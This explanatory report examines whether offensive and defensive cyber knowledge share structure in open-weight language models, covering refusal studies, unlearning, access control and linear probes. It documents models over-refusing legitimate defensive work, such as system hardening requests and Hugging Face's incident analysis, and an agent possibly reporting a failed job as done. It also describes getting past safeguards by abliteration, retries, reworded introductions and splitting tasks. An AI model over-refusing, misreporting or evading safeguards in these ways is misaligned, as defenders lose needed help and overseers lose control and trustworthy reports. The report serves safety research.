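# Whether offensive and defensive cyber knowledge are entangled inside open-weight language models, and how to measure it

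## What cyber knowledge in a model is, and what it would mean for it to be entangled

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Some of that writing is about computer security, including textbooks, programmers' manuals, reports of flaws and accounts of past break-ins. From it, the model acquires offensive knowledge, which people use to break into, damage or misuse computer systems, and defensive knowledge, which people use to protect them. The two kinds of knowledge have much in common. They are entangled if they also share internal structure in the model, so that changing one may change the other. This matters in practice because some capable models are now released in a form that anyone can download and alter. A developer who wants to release such a model without its most dangerous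 abilities needs to know what other abilities would be lost with them.

### Attack and defence in computer security

The US standards agency NIST defines a vulnerability as a known weakness in a system that someone may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. An exploit is software, or a sequence of inputs, that uses a vulnerability to attack the system. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program works from its finished form, without its source code or design documents. A penetration test is a simulated attack that a system's owner authorises to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

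Heartbleed, a flaw made public in April 2014, shows how much of this knowledge attackers and defenders share. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a widely used library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. To check that a connection was still alive, a computer could send a short message along with its length, and the machine at the other end would send the same message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the actual length. If the stated length was greater, the reply also contained whatever was next to the message in memory, which could include passwords or the private keys a website uses to prove its identity.

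Attackers and defenders dealing with Heartbleed both need to know which versions have the flaw, that the program accepts the length stated in a request without checking it, and what sort of data may leak. A defender can test whether a server is vulnerable by sending it a request with a false length and looking at the reply, which is also how an attack begins. After that, their tasks differ. The attacker has to pick useful secrets out of fragments of memory and use them without being noticed, while the defender has to add the missing check, install the new version everywhere and replace any keys that may already have leaked. Many defenders had not replaced their keys a month after the fix, when only 43% of affected websites had reissued their security certificates and 7% of the reissued certificates still used the old keys.

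The patch is useful to both sides, because comparing the program before and after the fix shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tried this with GLM 5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Text written purely for defence can therefore supply much of what an attacker needs, if the reader is skilled enough to work backwards from it.

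Some researchers divide cyber knowledge along a line other than attack versus defence. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of dual-use knowledge in language models, sorts sentences from a body of cyber text into practical ones, about hands-on, low-level offensive operations, and all others, whether conceptual or defensive. A general account of how an attack works is therefore grouped with advice on preventing it. The keywords for the practical group include the names of well-known attack tools and the basic instructions of x86 assembly, the low-level language of most PC processors. Analysts who take malicious software apart to stop it also read assembly, so the keywords probably put some defensive text in the practical group.

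### Weights, layers and activations

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and users only exchange text with it.

The weights form layers, which process a text one after another. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on a changed list. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They differ with every text, while the weights stay fixed when the model is in use. For example, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, studied biology knowledge by training small models with 254 million weights in 16 layers, where each layer passes on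 1,024 numbers per token. Each such list gives the position of a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Texts that the model processes in similar ways give points that lie close together, and "directions" in a model usually means directions in this space.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts after the main training. It usually changes the weights slightly and costs far less than training from scratch. Developers fine-tune their models to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again for other purposes.

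### Refusing and not knowing

A model that gives no useful answer to a question about an attack may be withholding the knowledge or may lack it, and a single question often cannot settle which. Asking again in different words is more informative, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) did so on a fair scale. It examined how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from an American college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

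The models refused students more often when they said they had permission, rejecting 21.8% of those requests. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the permission, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. A model that answers the reworded request already had the knowledge when it refused. The study counts vague answers that avoid useful detail as refusals, so some refusals may reflect ignorance, but the drop after rewording is harder to explain by ignorance.

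The same thing happens with open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

The developer of a closed model can back up refusal training by monitoring use, running separate filters on requests and answers, banning accounts and withdrawing the model. None of these measures works reliably once the weights are public, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training as well. This reversal is called "abliteration", and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models under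 that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers also cannot recall a release, because copies remain on private machines.

These facts have led researchers to try to remove the knowledge itself, either by unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or by data filtering, which keeps chosen material out of the training data. Both methods harm defenders if they need the same knowledge, and defenders do use open-weight models. CBS News reports that when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards of leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's reverse engineering because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to help with the investigation.

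### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The more capable open-weight models are, the more this question matters. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The lower end of that range comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering and cryptography, with difficulty ranging from technically minded novice to expert with ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

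The upper end comes from a simulated company network that a model must break into and cross in 32 steps without human help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months before it. AISI treats this as the weaker evidence because it used few such networks and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of cyber knowledge. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

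A later estimate is close to the upper end. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the group's index of cyber ability. Two closed models from March and April scored 157 and 162, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and the index differs from AISI's measure, so the two estimates together do not show that the gap has widened. The gap also varies by skill. In a joint UK and US test of exploit development, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

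AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two closed OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network has stronger security controls than the earlier one, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed on every attempt. If open-weight models stay about six months behind, they will reach this level during 2027, although AISI cautions that its July measurements do not predict whether they will repeat the latest jumps.

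### Four meanings of "entangled"

People who call offensive and defensive knowledge entangled may have any of four different things in mind.

Entanglement may mean that nothing in a model's activations distinguishes offensive inputs from defensive ones, such as a request to write an exploit for a flaw and a request to patch it. Researchers test for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Such confusion is plausible because the two sides share vocabulary, and Campbell and colleagues offer some indirect support for it. They predicted refusals fairly well from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and much less well from a list of alarming words and statements of permission. They infer that models learn a region of "harm-adjacent" meaning and that many defensive requests fall inside it. But all their requests were defensive, so they could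 not test how well a model would separate them from real attacks.

A second possible meaning is that the two kinds of knowledge occupy the same directions in activation space. This is close to the definition that Wybitul and colleagues use: two domains are entangled to the degree that they share structure in the network, whether in its activations, its processing pathways or its weights. A model can share structure in this way and still tell the two kinds of input apart perfectly. A simplified case makes this clear. Let the activations for a cyber text be

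h = s + t·u

where s stands for the subject matter (which program, which flaw, how memory works) and varies from text to text within some subspace, that is, a limited set of directions. The vector u has length one and points in a single further direction, at right angles to that subspace. The number t is +1 for offensive texts and −1 for defensive ones. A classifier that reads only the direction u recovers t exactly and sorts every text correctly. Within each group, however, t never changes, so all the variation among offensive texts lies in the same subspace as all the variation among defensive texts. Someone who erased that subspace to get rid of the offensive knowledge would erase the defensive knowledge with it. Erasing u alone would remove the label and leave all the subject matter in place. Real activations are far messier than this, but the example is enough to show that good sorting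 does not imply separate storage.

Others use "entanglement" for the damage that removing one body of knowledge does to the other, usually called collateral damage. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures entanglement in roughly this sense, using general facts and no cyber material. It disables the part of a model that encodes a fact for one task, such as answering a multiple-choice question, and records how much performance changes elsewhere. Wybitul and colleagues distinguish shared structure, as a possible cause, from collateral damage, as its effect. The distinction is useful because damage also depends on the method of removal. When they removed biology knowledge from the same set of models in several ways, one method raised the error on the material they wanted to keep about a hundredth as much as another did, although the overlap inside the models before removal was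 the same.

In the remaining sense, the two kinds of knowledge are entangled if a model cannot learn one without training on data about the other, however it stores them afterwards. A model could presumably learn to schedule updates and replace old keys without training on exploits. It is much less obvious whether it could learn to find new flaws, or to recognise an intrusion in progress, without descriptions of attacks. Learning offence may also depend on defensive data, since Lee showed a model deriving exploits from patches. That model, GLM 5.3, had presumably been trained on text about exploits, so the result leaves open how far a model could get on defensive text alone.

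None of these properties guarantees another. A model might need training text about attacks to learn intrusion detection, but represent the two in different directions. It might also learn about attack and defence from separate texts but represent both in the same directions, because both involve how programs handle memory. A careful removal method may do little damage to other knowledge even when the overlap is heavy, and a crude one can damage knowledge that shares almost nothing with its target.

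Much of the disagreement about cyber knowledge comes from mixing these meanings. One researcher finds that a classifier can separate offensive from defensive texts and concludes that the offensive knowledge can be removed. Another replies that nobody can defend a system without understanding how people attack it. Both observations can be true, because the classifier result shows only that the model represents the two kinds of text differently, and the reply concerns what a defender has to learn. But a developer can't use either one to predict whether a particular removal method would make a model worse at writing patches. That depends on how much structure the two kinds of knowledge share and on what the method does to the shared structure. Because these two factors are separate, there is a reason to use "entanglement" only for the sharing.

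## Three views on separating offensive from defensive knowledge

People mostly take one of three positions on dangerous cyber knowledge in open-weight models. Some think nobody can separate offensive from defensive knowledge, so defenders should have access to all of it. Others think developers can remove enough of the offensive knowledge to make a public model much safer. A third group would leave the knowledge in the model and control who uses it and for what. These positions overlap in practice. OpenAI, for example, signed an open letter supporting open weights and also runs Daybreak, a vetted-access programme. Few people on any side discuss activations or weights. They argue mainly from what attackers and defenders do, so it isn't obvious what their arguments imply about entanglement inside a model.

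### Why some think the two are inseparable

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the first position in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They begin with the economics of attack. A good exploit used to take a lot of expert work, so attackers saved that effort for a few valuable targets and used generic tools on everyone else. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. They don't have to be expert hackers, because if an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $1,000, the attacker makes money if more than one attempt in a thousand works. Small and badly maintained systems, which skilled attackers used to ignore, therefore become worth attacking.

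Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders have to predict attacks as well as find flaws. Current defensive tools can flag a possible vulnerability but are poor at showing whether and how someone would exploit it. An agent can show this by trying the exploit on a copy of the system, much as human penetration testers do now. The researchers therefore want developers to train offensive agents deliberately and treat them as "essential defensive infrastructure".

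Their argument against data filtering bears most directly on entanglement. They argue that many attacks don't depend on memorised exploit text, because a capable model can infer a system's weaknesses from how it works and construct an attack from there. In their view, the risk comes mainly from general reasoning and coding ability, which remain when a developer removes examples of exploits. An agent can also look up what its training data lacked. If they are right, the important overlap is between offence and general programming, and removing texts about attacks would achieve little.

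Zhuo and colleagues say that training agents to hack well can be harder than teaching them other skills, and the test results they collect are consistent with this. The best agents at the time solved 78.8% of the tasks in a test of repairing ordinary software, 28.9% in a test where the agent must find an input that triggers a vulnerability in a whole software project, and 12.5% in a test of exploiting real-world vulnerabilities. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap does not prove that hacking requires separate knowledge, and newer models have since become far better at attacks. But the researchers also report that agents handle specialised security tools poorly and that data on complex real attacks is hard to get. They expect progress to come from further training in simulated networks, where an exploit either works or fails. On this view, hacking takes more than general programming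 skill, and a developer could choose not to provide the extra training.

Their own remedy also assumes that offensive and defensive skills can be partly separated. They would confine offensive agents to sealed test networks and use the findings to build patches, tests and "defensive-only" agents, which would detect attacks, trace flaws to their cause and repair them. They think developers could safely release the defensive agents. But an agent that understands the cause of a flaw already has much of the knowledge needed to exploit it, as Lee's experiment with the Firefox fixes suggests. Either the two kinds of skill are more separable than the argument against filtering implies, or the defensive agents would be less safe to release than the proposal assumes.

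AI companies make a weaker version of the claim. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the use of language models in security as "inherently dual use" because an attacker who can identify a vulnerability can exploit it, while a defender with the same ability can patch it first. It adds that capabilities considered advanced today may later become routine in defensive work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove knowledge permanently, because which knowledge should be removed may change after the model's release.

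Still, the companies do not treat all cyber abilities alike. Their safety policies typically call for extra precautions when a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or when it could carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly all the companies also watch for the ability to discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Attackers and defenders can both use a "dual use" ability, but one side may gain much more from it than the other.

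The best-known public statement of this position is an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 70 companies signed early on, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined during the first weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and that defenders need comparably capable models to "detect, simulate, and respond to" threats.

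Of these three tasks, simulation gives the clearest reason for keeping offensive knowledge, since a model that simulates attacks has to be able to attack. Detecting an intrusion or responding to one less obviously requires a model that could have carried it out. The argument does not depend on how a model stores its knowledge, because a defender who wanted to simulate attacks would want both offensive and defensive knowledge even if they sat in entirely separate parts of the weights.

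Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, published a reply on 27 July. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, but disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants testing before release to settle the question. He gives the example of a capable model that might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years. Cyber defenders are better placed because they can sometimes write and distribute a patch within hours, but the aftermath of Heartbleed shows that many system owners are slow to secure their systems even when a patch is available.

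The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the best argument that defenders would gain more than attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional means. This point is weaker for unskilled attackers, who are the main concern of most company policies. Saxe acknowledges that the outcome depends on how fast defenders adopt the tools.

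Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### Why others think developers can remove enough

Under the second position, a developer only has to make a public model noticeably less useful to attackers, with drawbacks that defenders can accept. This does not require a clean division between offence and defence.

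Its supporters start from the weakness of refusal training. AE Studio, a company that does safety research with Anthropic, says that when models are trained to refuse, "the knowledge is still in the model, which is why jailbreaks keep working". A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Neither jailbreaks nor abliteration can recover knowledge the model never had.

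AE Studio agrees with much of what the first group says, but disagrees that the entanglement is unavoidable. It describes dangerous knowledge as "tangled up with useful knowledge", and notes that nobody can teach a model biology without touching on virology. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small module to a network for each sensitive domain before the main training. During training, GRAM directs what the model learns from dangerous material into the matching module and away from the rest of the network. The developer can later remove the module, which also removes the knowledge if the method works as intended.

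AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* lists cyberattack techniques alongside advanced virology as knowledge to isolate in this way. Amodei also mentioned the research as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. GRAM rests on the idea that training produces entanglement and that different training might prevent it. If so, heavy overlap in today's models would not show that every future model must have it.

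For cyber, the second position relies on the idea that some offensive skills are specialised. Most programmers cannot write a reliable exploit for a well-protected system, and even fewer know operational tradecraft, which means running an intrusion without getting caught. If a model learns these skills from identifiable data, a developer can leave that data out and still train the model on the rest of computer science. Zhuo and colleagues are on the other side of the debate, but their remarks about scarce attack data and unfamiliar tools lend this idea some support.

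Under their proposal, agents would train in simulated networks, learn from their own successes and failures, and might find strategies that no person has written down. A filter that looks for dangerous documents would miss these skills. To avoid them, a developer would also have to leave out this kind of training, and other people could still add it after the release.

Another premise of the second position is that developers can lower a model's risk without limiting its general ability. Henry Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". SaferAI had found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's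 offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

The comparison shows that two models of similar ability can differ greatly in how readily they help with an attack. SaferAI was observing refusals, so the comparison does not show that removing offensive knowledge works. An open-weight version of Claude Opus 4.7 would presumably have lost its refusals soon after release. Papadatos's distinction would hold for open-weight models only if the lower risk came from knowledge the model lacks.

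The most serious objection to removing offensive knowledge is that attackers can put it back. Saxe notes that attackers can strip the safety training from an open-weight model and then fine-tune it to be better at attacks. Supporters of removal can answer that this takes data, money and skill, which many attackers lack. Raising the cost of each attack would also hinder the cheap, high-volume attacks that worry Zhuo and colleagues.

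But attackers do not each have to do that work. If one capable group retrains a model and posts the result online, everyone else can download it for free. People already share models modified to stop refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". So the difficulty of relearning for the most capable group willing to publish the result matters much more than the difficulty for a typical criminal.

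### Leaving the knowledge in and controlling its use

Supporters of the third position accept that a model useful to defenders will also know a lot about attacks, and try to make it help the right people with the right tasks. The most detailed plan of this kind is "differential access", published in June 2025. Its starting complaint is that developers usually decide who may use a cyber capability by considering how people could misuse it, and seldom consider which defenders could use it safely. Some defenders therefore go without tools that attackers may soon obtain elsewhere.

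The plan has three levels of access. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, including by releasing weights. They would manage access to riskier ones by checking who the users are and giving some of them more access than others. By default, they would deny access to the most dangerous capabilities, with exceptions for a few carefully chosen defenders. To choose a level, a developer would rate the model's skill in each area from 0, for none, to 6, for that of a well-resourced state. The highest score would be the model's overall rating, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another would be rated 5.

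In one example of managed access, major software suppliers and security vendors get the full model with few safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, but not to plan a detailed attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version that blocks dual-use requests. At the strictest level, a government or developer might keep the model to itself and test other organisations' defences as a service, so that they benefit from its offensive knowledge without having it themselves.

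The proposal also pairs five offensive capabilities with defensive ones:

| Offensive capability | Defensive counterpart |
|---|---|
| Gathering information to support an attack | Monitoring threats and one's own systems |
| Writing malware and other attack tools | Writing and automating security tools |
| Using general and specialised tools in an attack | Running and adjusting security tools and controls |
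| Staying hidden during and after an operation | Detecting, investigating and responding to intrusions |
| Getting in through technical flaws or by deceiving people | Building secure software and fixing weaknesses |

The table makes the overlap look more regular than it probably is. The offensive list came from the company Pattern Labs, and the proposal then added a parallel defensive list, so every offensive capability was bound to have a counterpart. Some pairs are also more alike than others. Attackers and defenders may gather information in much the same way, but hiding and detecting are opposite tasks. A defender needs to know how intruders hide but may never have to do it well. A model could plausibly lose more of the ability to hide than of the ability to detect, though the table cannot show whether this happens.

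Another approach is to decide request by request whether the model should refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties for a developer to consider: how much of an attack the model would be carrying out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer demonstrates, how much the answer could improve someone's security, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Security experts developed the list by comparing pairs of requests that looked alike but seemed to deserve different answers.

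In one of their examples, a user first asks a model to check a private program for syntax errors, which contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws in the same program contributes a little. If the user also wants exploits for those flaws, the model would be doing the main technical work of an attack. If the user then wants it to find vulnerable machines on the internet and run the exploits, it would be doing nearly everything. All four requests draw on knowledge of code, and the last three draw on knowledge of vulnerabilities. They differ mainly in how much of the attack the model completes, so a developer can set a limit on that basis without separating offensive from defensive knowledge.

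Linder and colleagues judge offensive risk by the harm a single answer could do, because a small share of attacks causes most of the damage. For defensive value, they consider all users and combine the benefit of an answer with how often defenders need it. The technical expertise in an answer counts towards both, since a sophisticated answer gives more help to novice attackers and inexperienced defenders. The researchers describe the result as organised expert judgement and leave each developer to decide how much risk to accept.

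The framework ignores what users say about their purpose because attackers can lie. In one test, the researchers asked three leading models to search cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them and delete the activity logs. The models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied with the same request when it had another.

The framework's main weakness is that attackers can split a job into small, harmless-looking requests. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a real case. They say that developers also need systems that look for patterns across many requests. Running such a system requires access to the requests, which the developer of an open-weight model usually lacks.

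### When safeguards block defenders

Campbell and colleagues' study of the student defence competition is the main evidence that refusals hurt legitimate users. In the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Among requests that contained words associated with attacks, the models refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not.

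Refusals also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests to analyse logs. Campbell and colleagues say this is because some defensive tasks inherently involve offensive ideas. This explanation fits malware analysis better than hardening, which is among the most purely defensive tasks on the list. Overall, the type of task predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.569 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

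Newer models may behave differently, and because all the requests were defensive, the study cannot show how many attacks the same refusals would have stopped. Refusals of defensive requests are likely to become a bigger problem as defenders rely more on agents. A student can reword a refused request, but an agent responding to an intrusion may fail and may even report the job as done.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how this can happen. The intruders took more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media. To analyze them, Hugging Face had to send the closed models large numbers of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of the channels the attackers used to control their software. The models blocked the analysis because the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

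Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. Its staff used the model to reconstruct the sequence of events, work out which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). It advises other defenders to vet a capable model before an incident and have it ready to run on their own infrastructure, which also keeps stolen credentials and attack data in-house.

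GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse material about attacks, and SaferAI's test suggests it would be useful to an attacker for the same reason. Hugging Face hosts open models and signed the July letter, so it has an interest in the lesson it draws. Still, the failure of the closed models is hard to dismiss, and CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among those models.

The case provides less support for the claim that defenders need everything attackers know. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack commands and exploit code and explain what they did. Nothing in its account suggests that it needed the model to write new exploits. A model with that ability removed might have done just as well, as long as it could still read exploits.

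Both cases suggest that safeguards should consider who is asking, but this is hard to judge from the text of a request. Campbell and colleagues want models to consider intent and authorisation, while Linder and colleagues want to ignore any intent that a user states. The two recommendations are compatible if the developer checks identity before the conversation starts. Vetted-access programmes do this, but they would help a company like Hugging Face only if it enrolled before the emergency, and small organisations may find it hard to qualify.

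### When the weights are public

Access control has a more basic problem with open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". Zhuo and colleagues add that restricted models can leak and others can build their own versions.

Some people conclude that there is little point in restricting closed models either. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restrictions on Mythos, a cyber-capable closed model from Anthropic, achieve little if freely available models can do nearly the same things. Saxe thinks that determined attackers prefer open models anyway because nobody monitors their use, and would therefore give defenders wide but monitored access to closed models.

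Supporters of access control can reply that a delay is still useful. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, trusted defenders have that long to use the better models to find and fix flaws. The differential access proposal concedes that restrictions cannot permanently keep similar capabilities from attackers. It also warns that strict limits can leave most defenders unprepared when those capabilities spread. The delay therefore helps only if enough defenders can use the better models during that time.

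Developers of open-weight models can also delay a release. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. Many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install a fix, and users could remove any controls built into the weights after the release.

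The only lasting way to restrict a capability in a public model is to leave it out of the weights, so the third position leads back to the second. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM with this in mind. They consider separate models for different users the ideal form of access control, but training each one from scratch would cost too much. With removable modules, a developer could train one model, give vetted defenders the complete version and give everyone else a version without the dangerous parts. The developer could also publish the weights of the reduced version. Both uses depend on the modules holding most of the offensive knowledge and little of what other users need.

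### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of open research. But the positions also rest on factual claims that researchers can test.

If general reasoning and coding skill are the main source of risk, as Zhuo and colleagues argue, the parts of a model used to write exploits should overlap heavily with those used for ordinary programming. Supporters of removing offensive knowledge would expect some parts not to be shared, at least for skills such as staying hidden. The overlap may differ between skills, in which case a single figure for "cyber knowledge" would be misleading.

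A large overlap between offensive and defensive knowledge would not prove that removing the offensive part harms defence. The direct test is to remove an offensive skill from a model and then measure how well the model patches software, analyses malware and reads attack logs. If these abilities held up, the Hugging Face case would no longer be evidence against removal. If they dropped sharply, removal would deprive defenders of much of what open-weight models now offer them.

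Removal also has to last against a well-equipped group that has the weights and good training data and is willing to share the retrained model. A method that such a group can undo in an afternoon offers very little protection, however well the model scores at release. If relearning the skill takes nearly as many resources as training it the first time, removal has worked about as well as it can.

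The remaining disagreement is about what defenders need. Penetration testers need working exploits, while incident responders may only need to understand exploits written by others. If most users of open-weight models only need that understanding, developers could remove the ability to write exploits from public models and offer it to testers through vetted access. This would not be worthwhile if many small organisations test their own systems and could not pass the vetting.

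## What probes of a model's activations can show

Researchers use linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to test whether the model represents two kinds of input differently, such as offensive and defensive requests. Probes take little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway, but they require access to those activations, so outside researchers mostly study open-weight models.

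### How to build a linear probe

To test whether a model represents requests to exploit flaws differently from requests to fix them, a researcher collects many requests of both kinds and labels the offensive ones 1 and the defensive ones 0. The researcher runs each request through the model and records the activations at one layer. Many studies use the activations at the last token before the model begins its answer, because by then the model has processed the whole request, while others average over all the tokens. If the layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token, each request yields a list x of 4,096 numbers.

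The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which turns each list into a probability p that the request is offensive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. To compute w·x, multiply each number in x by its weight and add the results. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize the total penalty, which is −log p for each offensive request and −log(1 − p) for each defensive one. The penalty is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. Fitting does not change the model's own weights.

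The requests with p = 0.5 lie on a flat boundary in activation space, at right angles to the direction w. If some such boundary divides the two groups without error, they are linearly separable. This means little when there are no more examples than dimensions, because a flat boundary can then almost always divide them, however they are labelled. With 4,096 dimensions, a few hundred requests would be separable even with random labels. The researcher therefore tests the probe on requests not used to fit it, then repeats the procedure at other layers to see where the difference is easiest to detect.

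Most studies report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen offensive item higher than a randomly chosen defensive one. If two offensive requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two defensive ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the offensive request scores higher in three of the four offensive-defensive pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, guessing gives about 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly backwards. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a request offensive, but anyone who uses a probe as an alarm has to set one.

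Probes can easily reach high scores at detecting cyber risk. In an early project, *Large Language Models and Tacit Cyber Risk Awareness*, Delcourt (2024) trained linear probes on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, to tell high-risk scenarios from low-risk ones, and they scored above 0.96 at some layers. The neurons (single units within a layer) that were most active in risky scenarios mostly made words such as "virus" and "attack" more likely in the model's output. The model evidently represented something alarming about these texts, but that could be a general association with danger rather than detailed knowledge of attacks.

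### Why a perfect probe does not show separate storage

Adding numbers to the earlier example of subject matter and label shows how two inputs can have nearly identical activations and still be perfectly separable. Let s represent the subject matter and d the difference between attacking and defending, where s and d are perpendicular vectors of length one. An offensive input has the activations s + 0.1d, and its defensive counterpart has s − 0.1d.

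Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Because s·s and d·d are both 1 and s·d is 0, the dot product is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Each vector has length √1.01, so the product of the lengths is 1.01. The cosine similarity is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98.

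A probe with w = d and b = 0 still computes +0.1 for the offensive input and −0.1 for the defensive one, so it classifies both correctly. It would also correctly classify thousands of such pairs about different flaws, as long as the subject matter of each pair is at right angles to d. Only about 1% of each vector's squared length lies along d, but the probe's accuracy does not reflect this. Without noise, the accuracy would be just as high if the difference between the offensive and defensive vectors were a hundred times smaller.

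Deleting d would remove the label but leave the knowledge of the flaw, while deleting s would remove that knowledge from both inputs.

When a linear probe fails, the researcher has found no useful linear boundary between offensive and defensive content at that layer and token position. The model may still encode the difference nonlinearly or at another position.

### Ruling out other explanations

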